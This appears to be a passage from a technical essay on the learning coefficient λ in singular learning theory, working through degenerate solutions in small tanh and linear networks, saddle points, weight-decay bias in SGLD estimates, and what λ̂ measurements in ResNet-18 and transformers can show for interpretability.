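Two collapsed states can also have the same Hessian rank but different λ. For example, a tanh network with one input, two hidden units and no biases can be trained on a target that a single unit u*·tanh(w*x) reproduces exactly. In one solution, the first unit fits the target and both weights of the second are zero. The loss then curves in the two weights of the first unit, which adds 1 to λ, and contains a term proportional to (u₂w₂)², which adds ½, so λ is 3/2.

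Another solution gives both units the incoming weight w* and splits the outgoing weight between them. Let the incoming weights move to w* + e₁ and w* + e₂. To second order, the output changes by

(u₁ + u₂ − u*)·σ + (u₁e₁ + u₂e₂)·xσ′ + ½(u₁e₁² + u₂e₂²)·x²σ″

with σ = tanh and its derivatives taken at w*x. The loss is quadratic in the first two brackets, which add ½ each. If the units separate so that the second bracket stays zero, the output changes only with the square of their separation, and the loss with its fourth power. This direction adds ¼, and the total is 5/4.

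Both solutions compute the same function and have two zero eigenvalues out of four, but the duplicates are more degenerate. Their λ is 5/4 for any two nonzero outgoing weights that add up to u*, even if the weights are unequal. So λ cannot distinguish units on the exchange mirror from units that share only their incoming weights.

### Products of two matrices

For a linear network UWx, the smallest λ among all solutions has an exact formula. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) credits Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005) with the result for all layer sizes and ranks. When both factors are d × d matrices and the target has rank r, it reduces to

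λ = ½r(2d − r) + (3/8)(d − r)², plus ⅛ if d − r is odd

The formula gives 8, 8, 7.5, 7 and 6 for 4 × 4 matrices with target ranks 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Solutions in which both factors have the same rank as the target reach this minimum, by a theorem of Lehalleur and Rimányi that Hitchcock and Hoogland use for their benchmark. If one factor is invertible, the product determines the other factor, so the loss curves in exactly 16 independent directions and λ is 8 for every target.

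| Rank of the target | λ with one factor invertible | λ with both factors at the target's rank | Half the Hessian rank at the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

The first term of the formula, ½r(2d − r), is half the Hessian rank. The rest comes from the fourth-order part of the loss, which the Hessian does not capture.

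Weight decay leads to the degenerate solutions because it balances the factors (UᵀU = WWᵀ), which gives them the same rank as their product. In this model, even very weak decay therefore lowers λ from 8 to the value in the third column while barely changing the function.

The zero function can have λ = 6 even when some weights are nonzero. The solutions of UW = 0 form several families, in which the ranks of U and W add up to 4. In the 32-dimensional weight space, these families have dimension 16 if one factor is zero, 19 for ranks 1 and 3, and 20 for ranks 2 and 2. In linear networks, λ at a typical point of a family is half the difference between 32 and the family's dimension, which gives 8, 6.5 and 6. The origin is in the closure of every family and has the lowest of these values, 6. A solution with two factors of rank 2 therefore has the same λ as the fully collapsed one, although its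 Hessian has rank 12 rather than 0.

### Why counting orbit dimensions fails at fixed points

A common shortcut for λ subtracts the dimension of the orbit from the number of parameters and halves the result. It works if both factors are invertible. Any invertible 4 × 4 matrix G can act on the hidden layer, since (UG⁻¹)(GW) = UW, so the orbit has 16 dimensions and the shortcut gives (32 − 16)/2 = 8. At the origin, however, G changes nothing, so the orbit is a single point. The shortcut then gives 16 where λ is 6, which makes the most degenerate solution look like the least degenerate.

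The shortcut assumes that the loss rises quadratically in every direction that leaves the orbit. A smooth loss can't rise faster than that, so the result is always an upper bound. The bound is exact only if the orbit contains all nearby solutions and the loss is curved in every other direction. Neither condition holds at a fixed point. The symmetry provides no flat directions there, but many families of solutions meet at the point, and the loss between them rises more slowly than quadratically.

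A ball around the fixed point contains smaller balls around nearby solutions with the same loss. Its low-loss volume is therefore at least as large as theirs, and λ at the fixed point can't be higher than at those solutions. This is consistent with λ being equal along an orbit, because the rescaling orbit of (a, 0) comes arbitrarily close to the origin but doesn't include it.

The shortcut also has weaknesses outside linear networks. Zhao and colleagues report a result by Grigsby and others that two weight settings of a ReLU network can compute the same function but differ in the number of independent ways small weight changes alter it. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that half the number of non-solution dimensions equals λ in linear networks but is only an upper bound on λ in general. For example, the loss θ⁴ has one such dimension, but its λ is ¼ rather than ½.

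The jump at the fixed point also complicates measurement in practice, because training brings weights close to a mirror but seldom exactly onto it. At a = 0.001 and w = 0, the true λ is still d/2, but a sampler explores a region of finite size, and if that region includes the origin, the estimate can already take the lower value. An estimate therefore measures degeneracy at the scale of the sampling, which depends on n, κ, the step size and the length of the run.

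### A saddle is not a minimum

λ is defined only at a minimum, but noise can hold weights at a saddle. In the two-weight model with s > 0, the loss just around the origin is lower than L(0) in two of the four quadrants. The parameters with loss below L(0) + ε therefore fill at least half of any small disc around the origin, however small ε is, so their volume V(ε) has no exponent to measure.

The sampling formula still gives an estimate at a collapsed point, but the estimate can be negative. In the earlier example with targets 2.2 and −2, the loss at the origin is 0.005 above the best fit. With 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,620. A long sampling run started at the origin reaches the valley floor, where the average loss is lower than at the origin, so λ̂ comes out near −22.6. Lau and colleagues list negative estimates as a sign that the starting point is not near a minimum.

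The error is harder to notice in a large network. If the other directions contribute 300, the total is about 277, which looks like a somewhat more degenerate network. The saddle does not show up at all in a short sampling run. Lau and colleagues used a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3,000 steps for ResNet-18, and with these settings the noise moves a weight that has no gradient by only about 0.024. A run with these settings that started at the saddle would stay near it and return about −0.04, as if both weights were free, so an unlearned signal would count as degeneracy.

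*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the problem by replacing the loss with other cost functions, in particular the KL divergence between output distributions. The divergence from the trained network's outputs is never negative and is zero at the trained weights, so every trained point is a minimum. For the two-weight model with Gaussian errors, the divergence from the zero function is ½u²w², and the exponent at the saddle is ½. This approach measures only how many nearby settings compute the same function, not whether the network could reduce its loss.

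### Weight decay in or out of the loss

Adding the weight decay penalty to the sampled loss makes the origin non-degenerate, so the solution that weight decay favours appears to have no degeneracy. The two-weight loss becomes ½u²w² + (γ/2)(u² + w²), which curves upwards in both directions for any γ > 0, so λ rises from ½ to 1. For two 4 × 4 matrices, λ rises from 6 to 16, which is half the number of weights and the highest possible value.

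Whether an estimate shows this again depends on the length of the run. With γ = 0.0005 and 50,000 examples, the penalty alone would let a weight vary by about 0.66. Such a weak force has little effect in a run that moves free weights by 0.024, so the same network can look degenerate in a short run and regular in a long one.

Leaving the penalty out, as Lau and colleagues did, biases λ̂ in the other direction. In the two-weight model with s = 1, decay shrinks the product of the weights to 1 − γ, which leaves the data loss ½γ² above its minimum. The sampler can undo this shrinkage, which lowers λ̂ by up to ½γ²nβ. With 50,000 examples, this is about 0.9 for γ = 0.02 and 92 for γ = 0.2. In this model, λ̂ falls steadily as the decay grows, even though both weights stay in use and the true λ of the data loss on the valley floor stays at ½.

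If the loss falls noticeably when training continues briefly with full-batch gradient descent and no weight decay, the point was a saddle or lay on a slope, and λ̂ does not measure degeneracy there.

### Measurements in trained networks

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2, batch sizes from 16 to 1,024 and momentum from 0 to 0.9. They changed one setting at a time and used five random seeds per setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower estimate λ̂ and higher test accuracy. Training loss reached zero in most runs, so the networks could not be distinguished by loss alone.

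Collapse through gradient noise would produce all three trends, but Lau and colleagues did not count vanished or duplicate units, so the cause is open. The comparison with Galanti and colleagues suggests that lost rank is not the main cause. In their ResNet-18 networks, trained on the same data, batch size had almost no effect on the rank of the weight matrices without weight decay. But Lau and colleagues found that λ̂ fell as batch size decreased, in runs they treated separately from their L2 penalty experiments. Another possible cause is that a classifier that fits every training image grows more confident. Its loss then reacts less to small changes in the weights, so λ̂ falls without any change in the number of units.

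In the separate experiments, a stronger penalty also gave a lower λ̂. The strengths correspond to γ between 0.02 and 0.2 in the convention used here, 40 to 400 times the 0.0005 that is common for this network. Decay this strong could well remove units, but it can also make the shrinkage bias large. Lau and colleagues report that negative estimates were rare and that they discarded them by hand. Discarding these obvious failures does not remove any bias in the estimates that stayed positive.

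*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that weight matrices have lower rank under stronger decay, but their rank does not determine λ. In the 4 × 4 example, λ is still 8 when one factor is singular and the other is invertible.

An experiment could link λ̂ to collapse by estimating λ̂ before and after deleting a network's collapsed units. Deleting a vanished ReLU unit with a bias should leave λ̂ unchanged, while deleting a vanished tanh unit between wide layers should lower it by up to half the layer width. If neither result appears, the units had not collapsed far enough for the sampler to detect.

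### Reading structure from degenerate directions

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), argues that degenerate parameters make it harder to work out which computations a trained network performs, because many weights play no part in them. It names three sources of degeneracy: linear dependence between a layer's activations, linear dependence between the gradients passed back to that layer, and ReLU units that are active on the same inputs. It proposes describing the network in a way that these redundancies don't affect.

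Vanished and duplicate units are redundancies of this kind. A description of the network can omit these redundancies without losing any information about the function, so the mechanism of collapse supports this part of the programme.

It causes trouble for a further step in the argument, a heuristic that networks made of separate modules are more degenerate and that training therefore favours them. The expectation that training favours degenerate solutions rests on Bayesian statistics, where the probability of a region of parameters depends on

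nL + λ·log n

and lower is better. A lower λ can thus compensate for a higher loss. Lau and colleagues note that this role of λ is proven only for Bayesian learning and suspect that it extends to SGD.

In the two-weight model, SGD and the Bayesian score can favor different points. The origin and the valley floor both have exponent ½ for the function they compute, so λ does not favor the origin. With 50,000 examples, the origin's higher loss worsens its Bayesian score by 250, which rules it out. SGD with η = 0.1 and B = 1 still ends there because of the variance of single-example gradients, which λ does not include. A degenerate region in a trained network may therefore reflect the learning rate or the weight decay rather than a simple structure in the task.

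*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents λ as a measure of effective complexity that can separate models with similar training losses. Hitchcock and Hoogland describe its use during the training of language models with up to 100 million parameters, where changes in λ̂ have coincided with qualitative changes in behaviour. Collapse would add changes in λ̂ without a corresponding change in behaviour. In the 4 × 4 example with a zero target, λ falls from 8 to 6 while the output remains zero.

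For attention heads, the shapes of the matrices limit this confusion. Suppose a model has width 256 and heads of width 32, and its loss is quadratic in the query-key product. If a head's product is zero, λ is 4,096 when one factor is zero and the other has full rank, and 3,968 when both are zero, a fall of 3%. If the product has rank 16, the largest fall possible without changing the function is from 5,888 to 5,856, or 0.5%. A product of rank 32, the maximum, has λ = 7,680. A large fall in a head's λ̂ would therefore be evidence of a change in what the head computes, while collapse among parameter settings that compute the same function would probably be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

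This calculation ignores the softmax and the uneven variance of real activations. Measured degeneracy also depends on the sampler. In a four-layer transformer, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that SGLD could return plausible but wrong values for single heads with no visible sign of error. SGLD with adaptive step sizes gave more consistent values, and it failed visibly when its steps were too large.
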